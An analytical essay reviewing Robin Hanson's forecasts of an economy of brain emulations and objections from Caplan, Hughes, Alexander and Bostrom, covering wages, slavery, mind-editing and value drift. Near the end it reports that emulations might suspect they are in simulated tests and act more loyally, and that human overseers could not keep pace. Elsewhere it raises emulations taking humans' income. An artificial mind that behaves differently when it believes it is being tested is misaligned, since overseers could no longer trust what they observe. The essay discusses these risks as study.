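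Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason University, summarised this outcome as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots." Julian Simon argued that growing populations become richer, and Thomas Malthus that they stay poor. ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism*, which reports the summary, replies that this really means plenty for capital and subsistence for labour, as Karl Marx forecast. This matters because many people own almost nothing except their ability to work. Hanson says these people may or may not receive charity, and advises people to buy a wide range of assets beforehand.

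Even the wealthy would need their property to stay safe. Hanson compares humans in this world to today's retirees, whom workers rarely rob or kill although they no longer produce anything. He also says tall people do not fear a massacre by short people because the two groups live and trade together, so he recommends mixing emulations into human society. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* replies that such clever emulations can be expected to find a way to take all the humans' income. Caplan argued on the economics site Econlib in 2016 that Hanson's own description implies humans would probably be wiped out within a year. After a debate that October, Caplan reported that Hanson gave this a 30% chance, but Hanson commented on Econlib that he had meant at most 30%.

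The comparison of humans with retirees is weak because retirees have children and former colleagues among the people who support them. Humans would at first have such ties to emulations, but emulations running a thousand times faster than humans would experience two thousand years in two calendar years. Human shareholders would need courts and customs that lasted through those two thousand years.

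### The argument over redistribution

James Hughes, a bioethicist, called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). The two argued by email in 2006 and published the exchange as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Hughes wanted a basic income, limits on copying and laws on working hours. He also suggested requiring emulations to spend at least 30% of their processing time on themselves. He complained that Hanson treated a political choice as an inevitable result. Hanson answered that he was making a forecast, and that economists usually start by assuming light regulation because it is easier to analyse.

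Hanson asked Hughes whom he would tax and whom he would help. Suppose a copy family has a million members who own $1,000 each. Each member is poor, but together they have a billion dollars. A human with $50,000 is fifty times richer than any of them, yet may be closer to starving because food and housing cost more than computer time. Hughes replied that money should go from rich to poor in any case, but admitted he didn't know whether the law should treat such a family as one rich person or a million poor ones. He suggested a legislature with one chamber for personalities and another for bodies.

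Hanson and Hughes agreed on more of the economics than the tone of their exchange suggests. Hanson argued that a law could raise emulations' wages far above the cost of making them only if it prevented most of them from existing, and Hughes accepted this. Hughes did not see it as an objection, because he held that people who do not yet exist have no rights. Hanson thinks that creating lives worth living is good, so he counts their absence as a loss.

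Hanson and Hughes also disagreed about enforcement. Hanson imagines that hardware for an emulation costs $1 a year and that the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers could pay them $1 million a year legally, or run 10,000 copies of himself on hidden computers for $10,000. His copies would be unlikely to report him. To stop this, inspectors would have to check every suitable computer in the world, and every country would have to take part. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance, but expected better technology to make policing cheaper.

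Hanson's example assumes hardware that is very cheap and easy to hide. If one emulation needed about 20,000 chips, as Schons estimates for a simple one today, hiding 10,000 emulations would mean hiding 200 million chips. Limits on copying would therefore be easiest to enforce at first and become harder to enforce as hardware prices fell.

A tax is easier to defend than a minimum wage because it lets copying continue legally. Hanson suggested in 1994 that governments could tax emulations and pay the people who lost their jobs. A tax of $1 an hour on the lawyer would raise her price to $8.10. Human lawyers would still be out of work, but they would receive some of the money. Employers would also have less reason to hide workers from a $1 tax than from a minimum wage a hundred times what the workers cost.

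### Which results depend on institutions

Some of Hanson's conclusions follow from supply and demand once emulations are cheap and their makers compete. Others depend on particular laws, though he often writes as if supply and demand were enough.

| Result | Do supply and demand suffice? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The price of work falls towards the cost of hardware | Yes | Rival suppliers who are free to copy |
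| A few copy families do most of the work | Mostly | Similar jobs in large numbers |
| Output doubles within weeks or months | No | Energy, materials and chip plants that expand as fast |
| Copies keep part of their wages and can refuse work | No | Legal ownership of themselves |
| Humans live well on investments | No | Widespread ownership and secure property |

Free entry is the most important assumption behind the fall in wages. If one company or government owned every usable scan, it could restrict copying and charge $90 for an hour of legal work that cost $7.10 to provide. A worldwide ban or strict limit on emulations would also keep the price high. But if only some countries restricted them, the work would move elsewhere, and Hanson expects the few places that welcomed emulations to grow fastest and soon dominate.

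Even in a competitive market, someone other than the worker could receive the wage. Caplan argues on Econlib that emulations would be slaves, because employers could choose docile people to copy, test a few dozen copies to learn what they could do, and threaten the rest with pain if they did less. Hanson replies that slavery brings little profit when wages are already near subsistence. In the example, an owner who kept all the lawyer's spare income would gain only $1 an hour. Enslaving her would therefore hardly change the price of legal work, but the small profit gives her little protection, since an owner might still want it and would not need her consent to create or delete copies.

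Hanson reviewed the historical research on slavery and reports in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he still found no reason to expect that all emulations would be slaves. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, replied that some statements in the review were wrong. Caplan's broader complaint, which Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, is that everything depends on who gets emulated and that no standard academic theory can predict this. If employers copied the most robot-like people and enslaved them, Caplan says, at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book would be wrong. That may be true of the chapters on daily life and politics, but the wage calculation would still hold.

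The formula also doesn't determine the cost of hardware. Trammell and Korinek find that wages under full automation could rise or fall, depending partly on how much natural resources matter. If energy or metals became scarce, computer rents would rise, and the price of human work could rise with them.

If other AI systems cost less than emulations, as the 2026 memo expects, human lawyers would still lose their income, owners of machines would still gain, and growth could still speed up. Those results require only a cheap substitute for human workers. But the forecast would no longer include Hanson's copy families, their common speeds and near-subsistence wages, or the pressure that low wages would put on emulations' values.

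## What would change the values of emulated people

An emulation would begin with the values of the person it copies. Six things could give an emulated society different values from ours: the choice of whom to scan, selection among copies, each copy's separate experiences, cultural change that many copies share, deliberate editing, and errors in the emulation. They work at very different speeds, and only some push values in a consistent direction.

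### Values, power and circumstances

In Hanson's general account of value drift, what happens in any place and period depends on what the people and other actors there want, how much power each has, and what the world allows. A city might build fewer churches because its residents have become less religious, because religious residents have lost influence, or because stone costs more. Religious residents might accept higher stone prices but resent losing influence to people who do not share their faith.

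He lists seven influences on how values change, and each could operate among emulations:

| Influence | How it works | A possible case among emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Values change less when entrenched systems depend on them | Employers keep a copy family because their offices have adapted to its habits |
| Growth | Civilisation gains more power over the world | Emulations' values, whatever they are, affect more of the world |
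| Competition | Values that keep winning contests become more common | Employers copy the workers who accept lower pay |
| Influence drift | Power moves between actors at random | A family grows large because a laboratory happened to scan its founder early |
| Internal drift | An individual's values change in complex ways | Two copies of one lawyer come to disagree |
| Culture drift | Many individuals' values change together | A new religion spreads through a city of emulations |
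| Context | Technology, wealth and natural conditions affect the other influences | Cheaper computers speed up copying |

Hanson thinks the history of values looks like a random walk, a path in which each step goes in an unpredictable direction. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 equal steps values would be about 10 steps from where they began, compared with 100 if every step went the same way. Hanson sees no obvious limit to how far a random walk can go. He also thinks values drift roughly as fast as society changes in other ways. If a society ran a thousand times faster than ours and its values took one step each subjective year, they would typically move about 32 steps in a calendar year.

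The random walk is Hanson's impression of history, and he gives no measurements to support it. It also fits awkwardly with his book *The Age of Em*. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* quotes passages from the book in which Hanson expects poverty to make emulations more conservative than people in rich countries are now. If income affects values this regularly, some past changes that look random may have followed changes in wealth.

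### The first people to become emulations

The choice of whom to scan affects the values of emulated people before any emulation runs. Early scanning would destroy the brain, so living volunteers would probably be unusually willing to take risks. Hanson suggests that many of the first emulations might instead be cryonics patients, if the law made it easier to experiment on their brains. These are people who arranged for a company to freeze their bodies at death in the hope of later revival. They would not have needed the same courage, but they would also be atypical, because few people pay for such a speculative technology.

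Employers would look for talent. They might also want to scan children, who could adapt more easily to an emulated world. Oesterheld points out that this could favour ruthless countries and the children of psychopathic parents, who are more likely to be psychopathic themselves.

If only a few people were emulated, chance would also affect which values were represented. Suppose every emulated worker were copied from one of 30 people chosen at random. There would be a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that none of the 30 held a moral conviction shared by one person in 100. A conviction held by half of humanity could easily be held by 12 of the 30, or by 18, and its share among emulated workers could be even further from half because some people would be copied much more than others. All of this could happen without anyone changing their mind. The shift would be immediate, and observers could predict part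 of it, such as the taste for risk, but not the part due to chance.

### Selection among copies

Hanson argued in 1994 that if children inherit their parents' values, the values of people who have many children should eventually become common. His example is the Hutterites, an American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. This selection is slow among humans, and the world changes before it gets very far. Copying emulated workers removes the delay, because the copies do not have to grow up or go to school.

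The speed is easy to calculate. Let p be a family's share of the population, and suppose that in each round of copying it makes 1 + s copies for every one that an equal number of other emulations make. Its odds, p/(1 − p), then grow by a factor of 1 + s each round. After t rounds,

ln(p_t/(1 − p_t)) = ln(p_0/(1 − p_0)) + t ln(1 + s)

A family that fills 1 in 1,000 places and makes 5% more copies than the rest each round would grow to half the population in about 142 rounds. The logarithm of its odds starts at −6.91, rises by ln(1.05), or 0.0488, each round, and reaches zero at that point. This would take about 3,500 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than three years with one round of copying a week.

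| Extra copies per round | Rounds to go from 1 in 1,000 to half | At 25 years a round | At one week a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 694 | 17,000 years | 13 years |
| 5% | 142 | 3,500 years | 2.7 years |
| 20% | 38 | 950 years | 38 weeks |
| 100% | 10 | 250 years | 10 weeks |

Starting out rare does little to slow a family's spread. With a 5% advantage, a family that began with one place in a million would need about 283 rounds to spread, twice as many as a family that began a thousand times more common. Widespread refusal to work under some condition would therefore only delay the spread of willing workers.

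The calculation assumes that the advantage stays constant, that copies keep the trait and that society refills all its jobs every round. The last assumption affects the date most. If emulations were expensive and employers replaced them only once a year, the family with a 5% advantage would need 142 years.

Selection also requires people to differ in their attitudes, and some of the relevant differences already exist. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Employers who wanted workers relaxed about deletion might therefore find them without changing anyone's mind. Investors could speed up selection further. Hanson expects them to look for capable people with "extreme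 and pliable values" and lend them the money for copies, since such people would be the most likely to repay.

In the long run, he thinks, selection would favour families whose decisions earn the highest return on their money, because money buys copies. A family that was reluctant to copy itself would fall behind. One that made too many copies because it enjoyed its own company would become numerous for a while, then lose ground because the copies did not earn enough. Selection would therefore remove comforts that did not pay for themselves, but it would not make emulations as poor as possible.

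The change in values would also slow down once a few families with the most extreme attitudes held most of the jobs, because employers would then be choosing between nearly identical workers. Hanson says further change would then depend on how fast people's values shift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances.

Attitudes that don't affect anyone's output could spread too. Notes of a conversation with Shulman, published by Open Philanthropy (2016), record his warning that people are too quick to say evolution "favors" an entire value system. Natural selection usually works through small adjustments, such as a stronger response to smiling. Copying, by contrast, duplicates the whole mind. If the best lawyer at the lowest price also happens to be indifferent to cruelty, every copy will share her indifference, although no client asked for it. Selection among copies thus favors particular attitudes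 to work, pay and deletion, while other convictions spread or disappear by accident.

### How copies of one person grow apart

If one copy of an emulated person spends ten years collecting debts and another spends them nursing the dying, they will probably come to care about different things, even if both were copied without error. Technicians could check each copy against the original, as Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution*, but new traits could still emerge as the copies matured, learned and enhanced themselves.

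Some copies might try to differ from one another. Hanson claims that identical twins who live together differ much more than twins who grow up apart, though he cites no study for this. He reasons that someone with a million copies would try even harder to stand out, including in her values. If he is right, the largest families of copies would vary the most.

The speed of this change depends on subjective time. Nobody knows what 500 years of experience would do to a human mind. An emulation running a thousand times faster than life would accumulate that much in six months, and one running five times faster would take a century. Hanson suggests that very old emulations, besides growing inflexible, might go mad in some way we can't yet foresee.

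Across a large family with many kinds of jobs, individual changes would partly cancel out, so the average might hardly move even if members diverged widely. But ageing may move everyone the same way. Employers would prefer workers at their most productive age, which Oesterheld, summarising Hanson's book, puts at around 40 to 50 or older. Older people tend to associate happiness with peace more than with excitement, so a society made up mostly of experienced workers might differ from ours in temperament even if nobody in it had drifted.

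Much also depends on how long each copy lasts. If most copies worked for only a day, lasting changes would build up only in the longer-lived emulations they were copied from. Those emulations would still need to learn new work. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that when copies adapt to different tasks, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their skills. A firm that wanted to retain those skills would have to keep several versions of the same person, each developing separately. He also doubts that a mind's values are stored in one place where an inspector could compare them, so finding and removing differences could be expensive.

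Random changes in individuals could also shift a population's values in one direction, by giving selection new variation to act on. Suppose a thousand copies of one contented worker change at random, and one of them stops caring about free evenings. If her employer copies her and ends the others, the whole workforce becomes more willing to work long hours.

### Changes that many emulations share

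Individual changes do not cancel out when people across a society change their values in the same direction. Birth rates show how strong such a shared change can be. Bostrom cites a study of Western women in which those with a university education had 35% lower reproductive fitness than those with less than seven years of schooling. If evolution alone shaped what people want, this pattern should not last, but education and culture have changed much faster than humans can evolve in response. For this reason, Hanson regards Europe's falling populations as a temporary aberration.

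Hanson expects culture to have less influence over emulations than over humans. Human parents pass on their values imperfectly, which leaves room for teachers, friends and preachers, while a copy starts with everything its original believed. But copying determines only a copy's initial beliefs. The copy can then absorb ideas from the people around it as easily as the original could, and Hanson later acknowledged that emulations would inherit the human capacity to take on a very wide range of values.

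Whether selection would outpace culture depends on how much subjective time passes between rounds of copying. At a thousand times human speed, a calendar week lasts about 19 subjective years, almost a human generation. The family with a 5% advantage would then need some 2,700 subjective years to reach half the population, and religions have spread across continents in less time. Selection would outpace culture more easily if employers were very choosy, since a family that made twice as many copies as its rivals would need less than 200 subjective years. It would also outpace culture if copying rounds were very short, as they would be if employers restarted their workers every day.

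Because copies are similar, their values could change together more suddenly. Oesterheld expects strong correlation between the decisions of emulations that shared all their experiences until recently. An argument that converted one copy would then have a good chance of converting the others. In a society with only a thousand large families of copies, a preacher who deeply understood a few of the founders, the people the families were copied from, could gain a huge following. If a founder was hard to persuade, the copies could be too.

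The values of emulated people can shift together in almost any direction. Some of the change would follow from circumstances that forecasters can anticipate, such as low pay, while the rest would depend on which ideas happened to appear and who heard them first.

### Editing minds to make them work better

Researchers could also change an emulation's mind on purpose. Shulman describes how they might do this without understanding the brain. They would take thousands or millions of copies of one person and alter each one's software differently to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most of the altered copies would probably be impaired or mentally ill. The researchers would delete those, keep the few that worked better, and start the next round from them.

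This method could alter values by accident. The researchers would know that a change improved someone's programming, but not how it worked or what else it affected. They could measure programming ability in an afternoon, while a change in loyalty or compassion might take years of subjective time to appear. If they began each round as soon as they had the programming results, they would keep adding changes whose effects on values they had not seen.

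Only people who could accept the creation and deletion of many damaged versions of themselves would volunteer for this method, and such people may be less cautious than average about changing their own values. However, a moderately improved mind might work out how to continue improving without further damage. Longer pauses between rounds would give it more time to do so, but would let less patient rivals get ahead.

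In *Book Review* (2016), on *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues that employers would use edits to remove interests other than work. Hanson allows in the book that some emulations might suppress their sexuality. Alexander replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this, and he expects the change almost immediately. He also imagines stimulants that act only on the parts of the brain involved in concentration. Addiction and bodily harm would hardly matter, because emulations have no bodies and employers could restore a damaged mind from a saved state. His worst case is an employer who can switch a worker's feelings of reward on and off. He considers this worse than slavery because the worker would no longer even want to think about anything but the task.

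Hanson considered such edits in 1994, including the equivalent of torture. He expected someone to use them if they worked, but suspected that ordinary human values were varied and flexible enough for employers to find willing workers without them. That may be true while employers are still choosing among millions of people, but it is less reassuring once wages barely cover costs. A reader commenting on *Alexander on Age of Em* (2016), Hanson's reply to the review, pointed out that no company would turn down an emulation that did the same work with 10% less processing power. For the lawyer whose hardware costs $6 an hour, this would save 60 cents, more than half of the $1 she earns above her costs. Her unedited rivals would have to give up most of their spare income or lose their clients.

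How emulations are edited would depend on who pays for the editing. Employers would want diligence, but emulations would have their own reasons to edit. Shulman describes someone who cares only about her own future selves and is about to become two people. She cares equally about both, so she would want each of them to care equally about both as well. Even a selfish person would therefore want to make her copies loyal to one another, and over many rounds of copying this could produce families whose members are far more devoted to one another than those of any human family.

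### Errors in the emulation

An emulation might also change because its makers got something wrong. People can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still think and speak, which suggests a model could tolerate some errors in the fast signals between neurons. The update rules seem more delicate. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and benzodiazepines, prescribed for anxiety, interfere with forming memories. A single amino acid difference in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. Lack of sleep badly impairs the processes that make new memories last.

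An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might resemble someone on long-term medication. Friends would recognise her, and she would reason clearly, but her moods and the way she learned from experience would be a little different. Over time these differences could change what she cared about. An error might also push the emulation into a state that no living brain can reach, and then experience with drugs would be a poor guide to its effects.

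Small errors could grow quickly. If the model strengthened anxious memories by an extra 0.1% each subjective day and nothing else compensated, they would be 44% too strong after a subjective year. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a biological brain would reach that point in less than nine hours. Real brains can correct some imbalances, and a good model would reproduce this, but the correcting mechanisms depend on much of the same poorly understood chemistry.

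A modelling error would affect every member of a family of copies in the same way, whereas their personal experiences would differ. If laboratories worked out the update rules once and used them for every scan, an error in those rules could affect all emulations. An entire society might become slightly more anxious, trusting or stubborn than the people it came from. The change would have a definite direction, but nobody would know which direction in advance.

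Employers might not want to correct every error. If a fault in the model made emulated workers calmer and more obedient, families with the fault would win more contracts. If a laboratory later discovered the right rules, its emulations would be more faithful but earn less.

### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

Bostrom describes an extreme case of editing and competition, in which researchers learn to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different people. An emulation might then stop keeping her own arithmetic module and rent a better one when she had accounts to do. Later she might hire a language module to express her thoughts and an executive module to read her goals and run her life. Emulations who preferred to do these things themselves would be like people who knit their own cardigans. They might enjoy it, but more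 efficient emulations would outcompete them over time.

The result could be a rich and intricate economy of modules trading with each other, in which no one is conscious. Bostrom objects that nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth. He does not object to machines replacing biological humans, because he sees no fundamental moral difference between neurons and silicon. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but spend their lives on repetitive work, with no time for humour, friendship, art or love. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group summary of his later book, shows that he still took both outsourcing and the loss of consciousness seriously ten years later.

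In Bostrom's view, this could be a disaster even if conscious people survived. Their numbers might stay the same while their share of the world's resources kept shrinking. They might also give up their leisure early, as soon as they saw that people with leisure were going to lose.

One reason for hope is that people already do seemingly useless things, such as dancing, telling jokes and writing poetry, partly to show others how clever or healthy they are, and future minds might need to impress one another too. Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on this. Many displays in nature help animals attract mates, but emulations can reproduce without mates. An auditor could inspect an emulation's abilities directly, much as a lender today prefers a bank statement to an expensive watch. Displays can also be worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed by destroying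 their own wealth.

He presents the scenario only as a possibility. He also concedes that human abilities may not be so easy to separate. A mathematics module might work only with a language module that had developed alongside it, and both might need a matching executive module. Common standards could then be almost impossible to use, and the most efficient unit might be about the size of a human mind. But he sees no strong reason to be confident of this, because human minds evolved under limits that software does not share.

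Hanson is more confident, at least about the early period. In *Alexander on Age of Em* he argues that behaviours and brain modules exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to throw them out. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the benefit does not seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind can notice problems that a focused one misses. People who attend only to their immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex also help with. Hanson's example is Alexander, who has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and still writes long, careful essays. Hanson says there would be demand in an emulated economy for many copies of Alexander more or less as he is.

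These examples show that leisure and friendship are useful to human brains as they are now. This is a good reason to expect the first emulations to keep both, because nobody could safely remove anything yet, but a weaker reason to expect later generations to do so. Alexander's review describes how an employer could give an emulation a holiday, save her state at the end, and start every working copy from that state, so that a single holiday would give the firm many rested workers. The trial-and-error experiments Shulman describes could also reveal which parts of a mind its employer could do without. Hanson says he offers no long-term assurances.

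Neither side knows whether consciousness contributes to any work that an employer would pay for. If it is inseparable from abilities such as judgement or creativity, competition would preserve it along with them. Otherwise, an edit could remove it without changing the worker's output or giving her employer a reason to notice.

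## Whether the changes in values could be foreseen

A forecaster who knew that emulations were coming, and roughly what they would cost, would need some way to work out what emulated people would care about. Hanson thinks this is possible because he believes that people's attitudes depend heavily on how they live. In an October blog post, *Mistaking Context for Virtue*, Hanson (2026) imagines giving a large group of elites from 1700 today's technology, wealth and economic options. If they would soon think much as we do, then circumstances explain most of the difference between the values of 1700 and ours, and anyone in 1700 who foresaw the circumstances could have foreseen many of the values. If they went on thinking like people of 1700, a forecaster would have needed to predict three centuries of preachers, philosophers and wars to foresee our values.

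### What a forecaster has to go on

Forecasters know more about emulations than about most future people. The first emulations would be copies of people who had already lived ordinary human lives and whose friends could describe their characters. Copying costs money, so an economist can work out which attitudes to work and pay would spread. Historians can also compare attitudes before and after the few cases in which whole populations changed how they made a living.

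In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson tells Fitch that he works much like an economic historian, who describes a whole society from patchy records and fills the gaps with theory. Hanson has no records of the future, so he starts from a few assumptions and asks what standard social science would predict. He assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that engineers can copy minds, delete them or change their speed, but can otherwise alter them only slightly. When nobody knows why people do something, such as swearing, he assumes that emulations will do it too.

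He describes the emulated economy after it has settled and leaves out the transition to it, which he expects to be harder to understand. This is reasonable for wages, since competition would push them towards the same level from almost any starting point. Values may depend more on the starting point. If the first successful copy families happened to be devout, their members could still be devout long after wages had settled, and a forecaster who skipped the transition would not see why.

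### The people Hanson expects

Employers would copy only the best workers, so Hanson expects emulations to be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. He expects them to tend to be married, religious, clever, persistent, sociable, conscientious and calm, because he thinks such people get more done. They would also tend to be at their best in the morning.

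| Subject | What Hanson expects | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Perhaps 12 hours in each subjective day | Wages barely cover costs, and rivals like working |
| Religion | More of it than in rich countries now | Productive people tend to be religious, and poverty strengthens pressure to conform |
| Rank | Faster emulations have higher status, and strong central rulers are easier to sustain | A fast ruler can oversee more, and can give trusted posts to copies |
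| Ending a short-lived copy | Not death, but part of one's life that one chooses not to remember | People who see it this way get most of the work |
| One's own copy family | More trust than people now place in relatives or identical twins | Members share a past |
| Theft of minds | Great moral outrage | A thief could torture or enslave the stolen copy |

Some of these predictions are much safer than others. Hanson's prediction about short-lived copies follows closely from the economics, because people who refuse to make such copies lose contracts to people who don't mind. His prediction about religion depends partly on a pattern among today's workers, which may not hold in a group as unusual as billionaires and Olympic champions. The pattern might also have causes that emulations lack, such as the contacts and support that religious workers get from their congregations. An emulation with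 a million loyal copies may not need a congregation for these.

Hanson admitted to Fitch that he had "really struggled with" how emulations would feel about their own copies, because no present relationship is much like the one between copies. This is a serious gap, because he expects copy families to organise finance, law and politics, and those arrangements depend on how far copies trust one another.

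He also told Fitch that he may not have stressed enough how quickly employers would switch from experienced workers to much younger people. Most later emulations would remember a human childhood followed by a life spent entirely as an emulation. This weakens one of the best reasons for thinking that their values are predictable, which is that friends of a 50-year-old lawyer can describe what she cares about. Nobody knows what a child of eight will care about at 50, especially if she grows up among emulations.

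### Foragers and farmers

Hanson's most ambitious prediction is that if emulation brings back near-subsistence wages, it would also bring back the general outlook of farming societies. He considers the change from foraging to farming the most disruptive that humans have been through. Farming communities needed people to accept hard work, rank and strict rules, and they used religion and the threat of punishment to enforce them. Those threats work less well on people with money, who can more easily ignore them. He argues that as industry made people richer over the past few centuries, they drifted back towards the attitudes of foragers. He roughly identifies foragers' attitudes with today's liberal ones, and farmers' attitudes with conservative ones.

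Some evidence suggests that ways of living shape societies like this. Ben Garfinkel, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as bgarfinkel, notes that the spread of farming brought complex states, widespread slavery, and stricter hierarchies and divisions between the sexes. But forager bands varied so much that for almost any generalisation about them, some band did the opposite, so the contrast between foragers and farmers holds at best on average.

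The link with modern politics is weaker. In his review on Econlib, Caplan says that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated, because richer people and societies tend to be more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. This is a stronger objection to Hanson's broad labels than to his forecast, which mostly concerns religion, family and obedience. Hanson (2026) has since written that modern people moralise their personal lives less than the ancients did but the wider world more, a difference that a single scale from farmer to forager would miss.

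A more serious difficulty is that rich societies differ from farming villages in many ways besides wealth. Their people mostly live in cities, go to school for years and have few children. Emulations would be poor, but they would also live in cities, have advanced skills and be able to multiply without raising children. If schooling and city life weakened the old rules, low wages might not restore them. One test would be whether educated city people who lost their money became more religious and deferential.

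Hanson's explanation does allow for poverty in comfortable surroundings. It depends on whether people can safely defy their community, and an emulation who lost her job might soon be unable to pay for the computer she runs on. She would have reason to conform even if she had never been hungry. Hanson told Fitch that his assumption about where liberal values came from was "certainly questionable" but plausible enough, which seems about right.

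### Why Caplan and Alexander expect different people

Caplan predicts that emulations will be docile, robot-like slaves. He starts from the same premise that Hanson uses to predict what emulated workers will be like, which is that emulations can be copied cheaply, and he expects employers to choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life".

Yet Hanson also expects emulations to be obedient, even more conformist than people are now, and probably less creative. He told Fitch that animals living alongside humans became more submissive and developed smaller brains, and that humans did the same to themselves during the farming era. Large organisations have continued the process by rewarding people who did what their teachers, and later their managers, wanted. But Hanson's obedient worker has a spouse, a religion and an interest in office politics, whereas Caplan's has almost nothing outside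 work. They disagree partly about whether the most productive people can do without a life outside work.

Hanson and Caplan also disagree about whether emulations could refuse to work. Hanson argues that employers today rarely use physical pain, which suggests that it does little to motivate skilled workers. Caplan replies that workers who are free to leave would quit if an employer hurt them, so the rarity of pain in modern offices is not evidence about people who cannot quit. He cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed to produce a bomb in time. Their example shows that frightened people can do difficult work, but not that fear would get more out of them over a whole career than decent treatment. Still, Caplan is right that evidence from free workers cannot settle how an owner would treat slaves.

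Caplan and Hanson also disagree about how much human nature changes. Hanson expects our descendants to differ from us as much as we differ from our ancestors. Caplan thinks human nature has hardly changed, because he finds Shakespeare's characters and the historians of ancient Rome at least as believable as modern ones. If people adapt easily, employers can copy talented people of many kinds and let low wages shape their attitudes. Otherwise, employers have to search for the few people who already suit the work, who may be very strange.

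Alexander's main disagreement with Hanson is over editing. Hanson's portrait requires minds that engineers can alter only slightly, while Alexander thinks existing drugs show how employers could remove distractions and unwanted desires. If he is right, a forecaster who knew the scanned person's character could infer little about the worker. A commenter on Caplan's review similarly argued that anyone with unlimited copies to experiment on would soon learn to manipulate them and could remove their self-awareness. Hanson replied that there is no known part of the brain for self-awareness that could be cut out while the rest kept working. This is a good answer to the commenter but not to Alexander, because a stimulant can keep someone at her desk without anyone finding such a part.

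All three men expect emulations to work very hard, but they disagree about whether emulations would have marriages, religions or ambitions of their own. These make up much of what Hanson's description of emulations adds to his economics.

### How much Hanson expects to get right

Hanson's own estimate in his book, as Fitch reminded him, is that his forecast has less than a one in a thousand chance of being completely accurate. This is less damaging than it sounds, because a book that made 66 independent predictions, each 90% likely to be right, would also have less than a one in a thousand chance of getting them all right. More usefully, Hanson expects his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and to at least 10% allowing for the chance that they fail.

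Hanson told Fitch that he almost never builds one detail on another, so readers can reject some and keep the rest. But many of the details depend on the same few assumptions, and would all be wrong if employers owned their workers or could edit them freely. When Hanson asked how he compared with tenured social scientists given the same task, Caplan put him at the 20th percentile for accuracy and the 99th for the number of forecasts (Econlib, 2016).

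Hanson cites *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, as evidence that long-range forecasting can work. By one count, Kahn and Wiener were right about 80% of the time on computing and communication and 50% on other technology. Hanson also cites the engineer John Watkins, who predicted in 1900 that cameras would send pictures across the world. Alexander judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins expected English to lose the letters C, X and Q, presumably because people could manage without them. Alexander sees the same kind of reasoning in Hanson's assumption that competition will lead people to adopt the most efficient institutions.

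These forecasters did best on devices and quantities, so their record is little evidence of whether anyone can predict values. Forecasters also fool themselves easily about values. Hanson says people think about the distant future abstractly, which makes them stricter about moral principles and more prone to wishful thinking. Alexander adds that people who claim to welcome whatever values the future brings usually imagine values slightly more progressive than their own. Hanson at least avoids that mistake, since few of his readers would choose the future he describes.

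### A steady push and random wandering

Even a forecaster who knew what pushed values in one direction would have to allow for random changes. These build up at different rates. Over t subjective years, a steady push of μ a year and random movements of typical size σ a year produce a change of roughly

μt ± σ√t

At a thousandfold speed-up, the push over one calendar year is therefore 1,000 times that of a single subjective year, but the random spread is only about 32 times as large. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Values are on an arbitrary scale, with a push of 0.1 and a typical random movement of 1 per subjective year.

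| Subjective years | Calendar time at a thousandfold speed-up | Push | Random spread | Chance that values have moved in the direction of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 hours | 0.1 | 1 | 54% |
| 25 | 9 days | 2.5 | 5 | 69% |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 10 | 10 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 100 | 32 | 99.9% |

After nine hours, a forecaster can predict the direction of change little better than chance. After a year the direction is almost certain, but values could easily have moved anywhere from 68 to 132 units. If the push comes from low wages, this might describe willingness to work long hours. A conviction that has no effect on wages would get no push, but after a year it would still be about 32 units from where it started, in a direction nobody could have predicted.

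The forecast would be worse if the forecaster misjudged the push. Estimating it at 0.15 instead of 0.1 would cause an error of about one unit after 25 subjective years, too little to notice among the random changes. After 1,000 subjective years the error would be 50 units, more than the random spread. Random changes may also last longer than a year. If each new fashion in values lasted 25 subjective years before another replaced it, the spread after 1,000 years would be about 158 units, and the chance of guessing the direction correctly would drop to 74%.

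Human observers would have trouble correcting such mistakes in time. A human research team that spent three months analysing a survey of emulated opinion would publish results 250 subjective years out of date. Emulated pollsters could work faster, but human legislators would still need as long to read the results and argue about them. The emulations' behaviour could also mislead observers. Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect that they are in a simulated test, and to be especially loyal as a result.

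Emulations might not even share a single set of values to observe. Hanson told Fitch that communities running at different speeds would have separate cultures. An emulation could speed up, visit a faster community and come back to describe its new music, but by then the music there would have changed.

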